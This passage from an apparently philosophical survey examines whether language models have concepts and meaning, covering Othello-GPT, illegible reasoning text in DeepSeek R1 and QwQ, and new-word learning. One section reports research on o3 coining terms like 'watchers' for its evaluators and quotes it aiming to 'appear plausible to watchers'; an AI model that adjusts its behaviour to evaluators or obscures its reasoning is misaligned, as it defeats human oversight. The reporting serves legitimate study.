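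New names are harder to explain by borrowed meaning, as Lederman and Mahowald themselves argue. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably no human text uses it for him, so the model can't have borrowed the reference. Lederman and Mahowald offer this as an illustration and leave systematic tests to others.

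Somebody else's intentions might supply the reference, such as those of the model's creators, the people who rated its answers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald have doubts about each. The user may intend the new name to refer to whomever the text describes, but the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well if a random process had generated the same prompt. A simpler explanation would be that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. For anyone who gives this view some credence, the example is some evidence that the model has the attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it has.

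A defender of borrowed meaning could answer that "Marion Starlight" is shorthand for the description around it, and that every word of that description is borrowed. Researchers might settle this by replacing the model's internal state for Robespierre with its state for Danton. If the model's next statements about Marion Starlight then described Danton's life, the name would depend on a representation of a particular man, and the preceding text wouldn't be enough to explain it.

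### Two communities with the same statistics

English* shares its sentences with English by stipulation. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that two quite separate communities could also end up with the same text, and that this creates an "ambiguity barrier" for language models. He treats a language as a one-to-one mapping between a set of concepts K and a vocabulary W, together with its inverse:

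L: K → W and L⁻¹: W → K.

Speakers learn the concepts, the words and the mappings. They also learn how probable each word w_i is after each context c_j:

P_ij = Pr(w_i | c_j).

A language model receives the words and learns only these probabilities. A second community, living in a very different world, could have concepts K′ that have nothing in common with K. It could still have the same number of concepts and probabilities P′ almost equal to P, and because words are arbitrary, it could use the same ones. A model trained on the first community's text would then have no basis for linking a word to a concept in K rather than one in K′. Nissani concludes that the model's words have no connection to concepts, and so no meaning for it.

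For example, some islanders write one word in a log each day, "mip" for sun or "tov" for rain. In a distant city, railway staff write "mip" in their own log if the morning train is on time and "tov" if it is late. By coincidence, both logs follow the same pattern.

| Previous day | Chance of "mip" | Chance of "tov" |
|---|---|---|
| mip | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| tov | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model trained on either log learns these four numbers. After "tov" it gives the two words equal chances, which is correct in both places, and nothing in the model favours rain over late trains.

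Suppose the islanders add a third word, "lum", for a flood, which comes only after three days of rain. For the logs to still match, something must happen to the trains only after three late days, and as often as floods follow three days of rain. Even if each word's probability depends only on the word before it, a two-word language requires two independent probabilities to match, a three-word language six, and a 10,000-word language almost 100 million. Nissani relies on the principle that what exists is possible, however improbable. But the islanders' probabilities show only that a world with rain can produce them, not that a world without rain, water or weather could.

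Real languages seem to be far from symmetrical. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After seeing a few examples that linked the names of reds to numerical colour values, the model could predict the values for blues. The relations among colour words were specific enough that the values of a few words could be used to work out the values of others. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what words refer to, since different things can stand in the same relations.

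Quine's permutations give perfect symmetry, but they work on any language and any mind, so they aren't a special problem for models. For people, causal connections with things might rule the permutations out. Nissani thinks models have no such connections, because they never learn concepts from the world. But the model trained on the island log has a causal connection with rain, through the people who saw it and wrote "tov", and none with the trains. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that cats cause text about cats, which shapes a model's activations.

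The model still couldn't identify which community it had learned from, but a speaker can refer to something without being able to distinguish it from other things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, although she knows nothing that would distinguish him from other mathematicians. Mandelkern and Linzen think models can refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy implicitly defers to the website and that a model can't defer, so the argument returns to their second premise.

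Nissani accepts that nobody could learn a whole language just by reading or listening to the radio. Lucy also learned the name entirely from text, but his argument need not count against her, because she learned many other words by seeing and handling things, and they help to anchor the new one. A harder case is someone blind from birth who knows from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue. If her other words are enough to give "orange" a meaning, anchors in one area can support words in another. Models that take images as well as text have some anchors too, so the barrier could apply only to models that learn from text alone.

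### The octopus, the actor and the training task

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that word statistics produce fluency without understanding. In their 2020 thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk by telegraph while a hyperintelligent octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns around the word "tree" well enough to imitate one of the speakers. When one speaker invents a catapult and talks about it, the octopus has no patterns to go on, so it shouldn't be able to understand what a catapult is or predict how one works. In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the slogan for this idea, and argued that the text these models generate isn't grounded in any model of the world.

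This account predicts that a fluent model will contain no representation of the situation its text is about. One early test was Othello-GPT, which Li and co-workers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. From the model's internal state, a probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. When the researchers changed the internal state for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The researchers also left out of training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, and the model did equally well on those games. The model does represent the board, but later work found that it also relies on many narrow rules, so its version of the game may be less tidy than a person's.

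The octopus story also predicts failure with new inventions. Coding agents count against this prediction, since they now write and debug programs that didn't exist when their training ended. However, they can run those programs, while the octopus had no catapult to test.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this account, the prompt sets up a character, and the model continues the text as that character would. A model's apparent beliefs and aims should then shift together when the prompt suggests a different character, even if the facts stay the same, which word statistics in general do not predict. Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest in reply that each conversation might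 produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the variation. Coding agents that keep to a plan over many steps look more stable, but their goals still come from the prompt.

Role play gives little reason to deny that models have concepts. An actor who plays a surgeon convincingly without a script, and can answer unexpected questions from the audience, has to know a good deal about surgery.

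McCoy and colleagues start from the training task, which is to predict the next word of internet text. A system shaped by this task should lean towards common text, even when frequency has nothing to do with the answer. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, only one sentence fits a given coded message. For a perfect decoder, the first factor would be zero for every other sentence, and the second wouldn't matter. But if an imperfect decoder estimates that the correct sentence fits the code 90 times better than a wrong one, and the wrong one is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the decoder will favor the wrong sentence.

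GPT-4 made errors of this kind in 2023. It decoded such messages correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is just as simple but rare. For one message with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

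The octopus story doesn't predict this pattern, because shifting letters doesn't require experience of the world. Role play doesn't predict it either, because the character stays the same throughout. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases would be harder than others, not that models couldn't do them, so better results from later models don't refute their claim. They also set aside the training that follows next-word prediction.

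A more recent example fits their account. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, report that models kept giving this answer when the riddle stated that the parent who died was the mother. They compare this to a mistake people often make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark, and we don't conclude from this that they lack the concept of Noah.

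### Do these explanations rule out concepts?

People often use accounts like these to dismiss a model's abilities, arguing, for example, that it can't be reasoning because it is only predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this inference requires that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the dismissive one is better.

They think these conditions are harder to meet than people realise. A person's behaviour can be explained in terms of neurons, and most people don't think this shows that she has no beliefs. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is both a next-word task and an arithmetic task, and a model could learn arithmetic to do it. "It predicts the next word" is also not a very good explanation, because it fits whatever a model outputs and so gives no basis for expecting one output over another. There are exceptions,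 such as when a model describes experiences. Training text is full of people describing theirs, which may completely explain the model's descriptions without it having any experiences.

*Embers of Autoregression* gives a more informative account, because it predicts which errors a model will make. But McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve, and explicitly don't claim that the model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule. Their account therefore leaves open what algorithm the model uses and whether that algorithm involves concepts.

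Errors are also weaker evidence than they look. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular test. To test a model's sensitivity to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or check which sentence it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative answers.

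Comparisons with people can be unfair in other ways. In one study, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence, for instance by ignoring people's mistakes while counting machines' mistakes.

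People could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, so it needs a constraint. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle rather than on missing competence should be able to remove that obstacle and show that performance recovers, as Lampinen did.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general. A model that has learned a general method of addition is competent even if no person would add that way, unlike a model that has memorised a huge table of sums and fails on any sum outside it. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, the clearest examples available, but only as a guide to what to look for. Understanding such a model by mechanism would therefore require describing a real competence in terms of unfamiliar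 steps.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations because they meet conditions taken from several philosophical theories. A model's states carry information about the world, affect its output, support recognisable reasoning and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They also result from a selection process, because training keeps the weights that improve prediction. Representing the world can help with prediction, since a model will predict the next word of a physics textbook better if it captures some physics. Against this, some models that had learned that A is B failed to infer that B is A, and one study found that models which performed well on navigation tasks had incoherent internal maps. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence for representation is strong, but that whether models have beliefs and desires is still an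 open question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also separate the question of whether a system has a mind from whether its words mean anything. Someone who knows no French can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. She has beliefs and concepts, but it is doubtful that she means anything by the sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore be right that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, even if its activations represent spiders, Othello boards or things people have no word for.

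## Unreadable reasoning text in DeepSeek R1 and other models

The sentences discussed so far look like English, but reasoning models sometimes write text that doesn't. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes everything in a successful attempt a little more likely. A reward for correct answers doesn't require the chain of thought to be readable. If a model solved problems in words that nobody could follow, those words might express concepts that people lack, or they might express nothing.

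### Jose's study

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. One of R1's chains of thought about a chemistry problem ended with "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot Answer is" and the number 2.

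The questions were graduate-level science problems from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o gave each chain of thought an illegibility score, which averaged 4.6 for R1-Zero, 4.3 for R1 and 3.8 for QwQ. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained in the same way.

Jose also tested whether the unreadable passages helped the model, by cutting off the chain of thought once it passed a threshold of illegibility and making the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53 percent. This test used QwQ, not R1, and the cut removed everything after the threshold, including any readable reasoning that followed. The drop therefore doesn't show that the unreadable passages themselves helped, since cutting readable reasoning short could also lower accuracy.

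### Three ways to read it

The text might be a shorthand that carries meaning for the model. If so, researchers could try to translate it, and some of its terms might stand for concepts that only machines have.

Alternatively, the text might help the model without meaning anything. The network runs once for every token it writes, so even a meaningless token gives it another round of computation. Jose suggested that odd tokens might be useful in this way. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) proposed that filler might also help a model move on from a failed line of reasoning by pushing it further back in the text, much as a person takes a walk before trying again. One reader replied that she chants "math math math" to herself to get in the right frame of mind. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues,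 2026) makes a similar distinction between encoded reasoning, which the text expresses in a code, and internalized reasoning, which takes place in the activations while the text is filler.

The unreadable text might instead come from a problem in training or in the software that runs the model. Suppose that during training a model makes a good deduction, happens to repeat a word five times, and then gets the right answer. The reward strengthens the repetition along with the deduction. A team at Meta saw something like this when training a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later if some successful attempts contained it.

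1a3orn lists six possible causes in all, including aimless drift and a clash between two learned habits, and suggests evidence that would distinguish them. Removing a working shorthand should hurt performance badly, while removing an accidental by-product should hardly matter. Filler that clears the model's context should come in large blocks. A language should also roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, by which the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to

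1 / (r + b)^a,

where a and b are constants. This last test is weak, because random typing can produce a similar distribution. The removal test has a problem too, which Jose pointed out. A model that normally writes odd tokens is in an unfamiliar situation without them, and might do worse for that reason alone.

### The same model on another host

DeepSeek published R1's weights, which lets many companies run the model for paying customers. Jose's requests went to one of these hosts, Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and rarely seen unreadable reasoning from it, suspected a fault at Targon. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three attempts at each, and the same grader, but sent the requests to another host, Novita.

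| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought from Novita scored above 5. Jose's paper reported that 29.4 percent of R1's scores were 7 or more, a higher share than in the published data, and nostalgebraist could not work out why the two differed.

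The accuracy figures help show which host had the fault. Jose had noticed earlier that some hosts returned readable text, but thought they were running compressed versions of R1, which store its weights with less precision. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same 8-bit compression. Novita's copy also gave better answers, whereas a damaged copy should have given worse ones.

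In the original data, 42 of the 60 least legible attempts ended in a wrong answer, but hard questions could produce both gibberish and mistakes. On the questions where Targon's text averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78 percent of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of Novita's. Choosing questions on which Targon did especially badly probably exaggerates the gap, but Novita was also more accurate overall.

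nostalgebraist did not identify what was wrong at Targon. It is easy to see how a fault in the software could produce such text, though. The software that turns a model's scores into probabilities has a setting called temperature, T, and makes the probability of each token proportional to

exp(score / T).

If a sensible token scores 6 points more than a nonsensical one, it is about 400 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but only about 20 times as likely at a temperature of 2. If these were the only two tokens, the software would pick the nonsensical one about twice in 1,000 choices at the lower temperature and 47 times at the higher. The model then has to continue from text that includes the stray token. Jose remembered that illegible text was rarer at a low temperature, but nobody has shown that temperature caused the problem here.

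Jose found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have checked how well R1 performed on different hosts instead of relying on their labels.

Jose still defends the evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He argues that it might be worse than readable reasoning but still better than none. nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run hadn't tested this, but doubted that it was true of Targon's gibberish. Jose had also collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found almost no overall relationship between legibility and correctness. Many individual questions did show a relationship, with the more legible attempts doing better on some and worse on others, but some such differences would appear by chance. Jose also thinks the QwQ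 results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident.

### What the grader counted as illegible

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a second re-run of Jose's code, in which R1 again wrote no gibberish. This run also used Novita, so it doesn't show whether R1 would write gibberish on other hosts. R1's worst chain of thought, which scored 5, was a long attempt at an organic chemistry problem. It named a plausible product early on, then kept reconsidering which way the product's side groups pointed. A chemist might find it tedious but could follow it.

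QwQ's illegibility scores were high again when the test was repeated, so the next step was to find out what the scores measured. QwQ often switches to Chinese while reasoning. GPT-4o-mini translated a random sample of passages in non-Latin script and judged nearly all of them coherent in context. Yet chains of thought with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score. So were those that often backtracked, with phrases like "Wait, maybe I messed up". GPT-4o's explanations of its scores mentioned both features.

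When GPT-4o scored Jose's original R1 data again, the results were largely the same. This consistency doesn't show that it was measuring the right thing, and other models given the same instructions disagreed with it considerably about the QwQ texts. Jose had also heard that the grader gave some readable but difficult text too high a score, though he considered this a smaller problem than the hosting.

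This weakens the 53 percent result further, because the grader's scores also determined where the text was cut. If QwQ's text passed the threshold when it switched to coherent Chinese, the cut removed ordinary reasoning, and a drop in accuracy would be expected. In an informal follow-up, QwQ was given complete chains of thought and answered from them. It did better with the less legible ones, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

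Before calling a text alien, researchers should therefore rule out a broken system and a poor grader. They can run the same weights on several hosts and compare both the text and the accuracy of the answers. They can then give the worst-scoring passages to people who know the subject and the languages involved. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is right about most things, which is a bad assumption to make about text from a misconfigured server. People understand R1's gibberish a little, in that they can predict it will go away when the host changes, but there is no good reason to think that a translation exists.

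### Shorthand that turns out to be human

Some odd reasoning text carries meaning. In *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, 1a3orn gave DeepSeek's later V3.2 model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces, abbreviated the names and sometimes used a Chinese word. DeepSeek had penalised long chains of thought in training, so these changes could have been the start of a new, more compact language.

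But the abbreviations didn't save tokens, though they would shorten the work for a person, who writes letter by letter. "Dog" is one token in the model's vocabulary and "Dg" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each. When 1a3orn wrote out the words in a 92-token passage of the model's shorthand, the passage shrank to 89 tokens.

Another clue is that in one example the model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, where it evidently meant 也不知道 ("also don't know"). Both phrases end in a character pronounced "dào", and people who type Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed this way.

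In these examples, people were able to understand the text by translating it. The text looked private because it resembled notes someone had written quickly for herself. The examples show that terse, ungrammatical text is poor evidence of a new language, though they don't rule out that training could produce one.

### The dispute over o3's vocabulary

The best evidence that words can acquire new uses in training comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of o3 saved at successive points in its training, before any safety training. They checked whether each use of words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios referred to something inside the scenario or to whoever might be checking or scoring the model from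 outside. The early versions rarely used these words, while later versions used them more often, and more often for something outside the scenario.

In one passage o3 wrote that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests", and a reader can work out from this what "watchers" are. o3 also came to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, much as people use "Hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these new uses because the words look ordinary. Once found, the uses could be explained in human concepts, unlike a word whose meaning only machines share. A further test would be to replace "watchers" with "graders" and see whether the model continues in the same way.

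Other words are much harder to explain. The released version of o3 sometimes repeats "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "overshadow" many times, as in "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". 1a3orn reports that "marinade" occurs more than 8,000 times as often in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in normal human text. Such ratios are less dramatic than they sound, because the words are rare in human text. A word that people use once in ten million words would still appear only about once in 1,250 words if it were used 8,000 times as often.

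In the replies to *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, 1a3orn at first suspected that OpenAI and its partners had published only the strangest examples, perhaps one in a thousand, but withdrew this after seeing how common the strange words were. 1a3orn still thinks the repetition is a defect, and that better training would remove it and improve performance. Schoen partly agrees, saying that the repetition seems to come almost entirely from the later safety training, and that earlier versions of o3 had shifting word meanings without the endless repetition.

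Schoen and nostalgebraist still disagree about what normally happens when developers reward correct answers and do nothing to keep the text readable. Schoen expects meanings to drift, and points to R1-Zero, whose mixed languages and poor readability led DeepSeek to train R1 on readable examples first. nostalgebraist replies that many models from other companies, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English. Schoen answers that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, in which case its readability isn't evidence about the normal case. nostalgebraist then asks what evidence could count against Schoen's view if readable text never does.

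That complaint is fair, and outsiders can't resolve it without knowing how each company trained its models. OpenAI's later models add little evidence. Some of GPT-5's reasoning contains the same strange words, but it may have inherited them from o3 or from a base model they share, in which case GPT-5 is not an independent example.

The two sides agree more than their heated exchange suggests. Schoen says nobody is claiming that models invent a new language from scratch, and 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave existing words more specialised meanings. As 1a3orn points out, new jargon doesn't make a new language, and people can usually learn jargon. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model writes somewhat denser reasoning than earlier Claude models, with more jargon and difficult language. That makes the reasoning harder to translate, but doesn't suggest that translation is impossible.

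### Whether weaker models can follow the reasoning

If a model reasoned in a private code, its text should be of little use to other models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful reasoning text is to weaker models. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave the beginning of each chain to two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue the reasoning and answer the question.

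For each reasoning model, μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after they have seen the first x percent of the steps. The main measure, which Roytburg and colleagues call first-order transfer utility, is the average of μ(x) over all values of x. Suppose the small models get 20 percent of answers right after a quarter of the steps, 40 percent after half, 60 percent after three quarters and 100 percent at the end. The score over these four points would be 55 percent. It would be much lower if everything useful came in the last step.

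Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on this measure, an updated version of R1 third, and QwQ fourth. Two of the model families that Jose had singled out for nonsense therefore wrote some of the most useful text for small models from other companies. Text in a private code would probably not help those models. R1 and QwQ both write a great deal, but the ranking stayed fairly stable after an adjustment for length.

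However, the test included only problems that all the large models had solved, and Jose found the least legible text on harder questions. A small model might also benefit from text that a person couldn't read.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked near the bottom for how useful its text was. The more accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful text, but a correlation of −0.35 among so few models is weak evidence of a trend. A low score could also result from omitted steps rather than unfamiliar concepts. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, and even a mathematician loses many readers when she leaves out steps she finds obvious.

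## Machine concepts that people have tried to learn: a word, chess ideas and proofs

Some researchers have looked for concepts that a machine has and people lack, in the hope of learning them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will take new words. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a familiar label can mislead. For example, in 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. A made-up name would remind researchers that the neuron may respond to something that only overlaps with sentiment.

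Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim respond to the objection that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models improve. They argue that this may hold while machines are catching up with people, but not once machines are ahead. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished the commentators, and they say people still don't understand the general idea behind it.

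Another objection is that people can describe any new thing by combining old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, adding only that such descriptions may be long and clumsy, and that someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would never come up with "houseboat". Their claim is therefore weaker than the one in their title, and Davidson could have accepted it. They also grant that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it, which was the problem with Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish".

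### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested their method, neologism learning, at length in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. The method first teaches the model a word and then asks the model about it. The word could stand for one-sentence answers, for example.

1. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and start its embedding as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate".
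2. They take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~c answer" to each, where ~c is the new token. They pair each question with a one-sentence answer and with the long answer the model would normally give.
3. They adjust the new embedding until the one-sentence answers become more probable than the long ones. Every other number in the model stays frozen.
4. They ask the model what the new word means.
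5. They put the model's description into the prompt in place of the new word and check whether the answers are still short.

They call the last step plug-in evaluation. It matters because a model can produce a confident definition of anything. The freezing also matters because it keeps everything the model learns about the concept in one list of numbers and leaves its answers to prompts without the new word unchanged.

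The main tests used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Each word had 2,100 training examples, and the researchers tested it on 100 new questions. They scored a word or description by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result − usual) / (examples − usual).

A score of 100 percent means that the model behaved like the examples, and a higher score means that it overshot them.

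| What the examples had in common | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the new words scored 92 percent, the long descriptions 83 percent, and the first synonym the model listed 25 percent. The method also worked for five subtler concepts from a public test set, such as references to payments and salaries. For four of the five, the new word did about as well as spelling out the concept in the prompt.

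The long descriptions are not entirely Gemma's own. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have based the instruction on the style of Gemma's answers rather than their content.

A high score also doesn't show that a description means the same as the word. The wrong answers used in training contained factual errors, but the description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127 percent because gibberish is very wrong, though writing gibberish is a different mistake from getting a date wrong. Quine's linguist had the same difficulty, since "rabbit" and "rabbit part" passed all her early tests equally well.

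A different problem with the synonyms is that they often seem to reflect what the embedding meant before training. The embedding for overusing "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which had much effect. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

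In all these cases people chose the concept. In an earlier experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to learn one from the model. They had a Gemma model rate its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between those it rated highest and lowest. Asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe. Asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused to give a recipe, and it often rated refusals lowest. On average, the model rated its answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to the second 3.2. So the word captured something of the model's standard, though people learned only a modest amount from it.

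A later test came closer to a concept that people can't use for themselves. The researchers trained a word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. Requests with the new word succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Nobody could tell which of two answers fits the definition just by reading them, although anyone can understand the definition itself.

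### The case of "lack"

The best-known result came from an informal early experiment in which the researchers trained a word on one-sentence answers and then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply gave the word a made-up origin, as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and "void" among others. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the researchers had hoped for something like "concise" and thought "lack" was a failure.

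Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma replied, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never had the new embedding, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to another word but that has the same effect on machines. They checked one simple explanation, that "lack" might share a token with a word such as "laconic", and found no overlap.

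The new word probably doesn't express a machine-only concept. Its training examples came from an instruction to answer in a single sentence, which is a human category. The tiramisu recipe is recognisably curt, and English has plenty of words for that, though "lack" is an odd name for it. Hewitt's blog post gives the best reason to think otherwise. Asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" describes the new word's effect better than the researchers' own label does. But their label may just have been a poor one. "Clipped" or "deadpan" might fit as well as "lack", and this would be easy to check.

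By the scoring rule above, "lack" moved Gemma about 65 percent of the way to one-sentence answers:

(15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 0.65.

In the later tests "statement" reached 86 percent and "text" 60 percent, while "record" had no effect. So "lack" isn't the only word that shortens replies when put before "answer" in a request, but not every word does. The transfer to Gemini is striking, but it would be more so if the second model had come from another company, since two Google models may share training data or methods.

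People can therefore predict what "lack" will do and translate it fairly well, but nobody has shown why it works. A person given the same odd request might guess that something should be missing from the answer, and the model may have learned that association from human text. In that case the synonym would not be machine-only, because people could also see it after a moment's thought.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

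A system that outperforms every person and did not learn from people is a better place to look for new concepts. AlphaZero is such a system, though it is not a language model. It learned chess by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another chess network and found that probes recovered ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations, but it could also mean that the network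 had already used those ideas and then discarded them. In either case, probes for human concepts can't show what replaced them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched without human labels. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with an inferior line that it had considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scored the chosen line higher at every step t:

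v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the better and the worse line. If these were (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2) at some step, the vector (1, 0, 0) would score them 4 and 1 and ignore the entries on which they agree. They reversed the inequality to find plans whose point is to avoid something.

A vector found in this way might be noise, or an idea that every club player knows, so the researchers applied two filters. The first, teachability, tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrate the concept, then trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student improved faster than when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed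 97.6 percent of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

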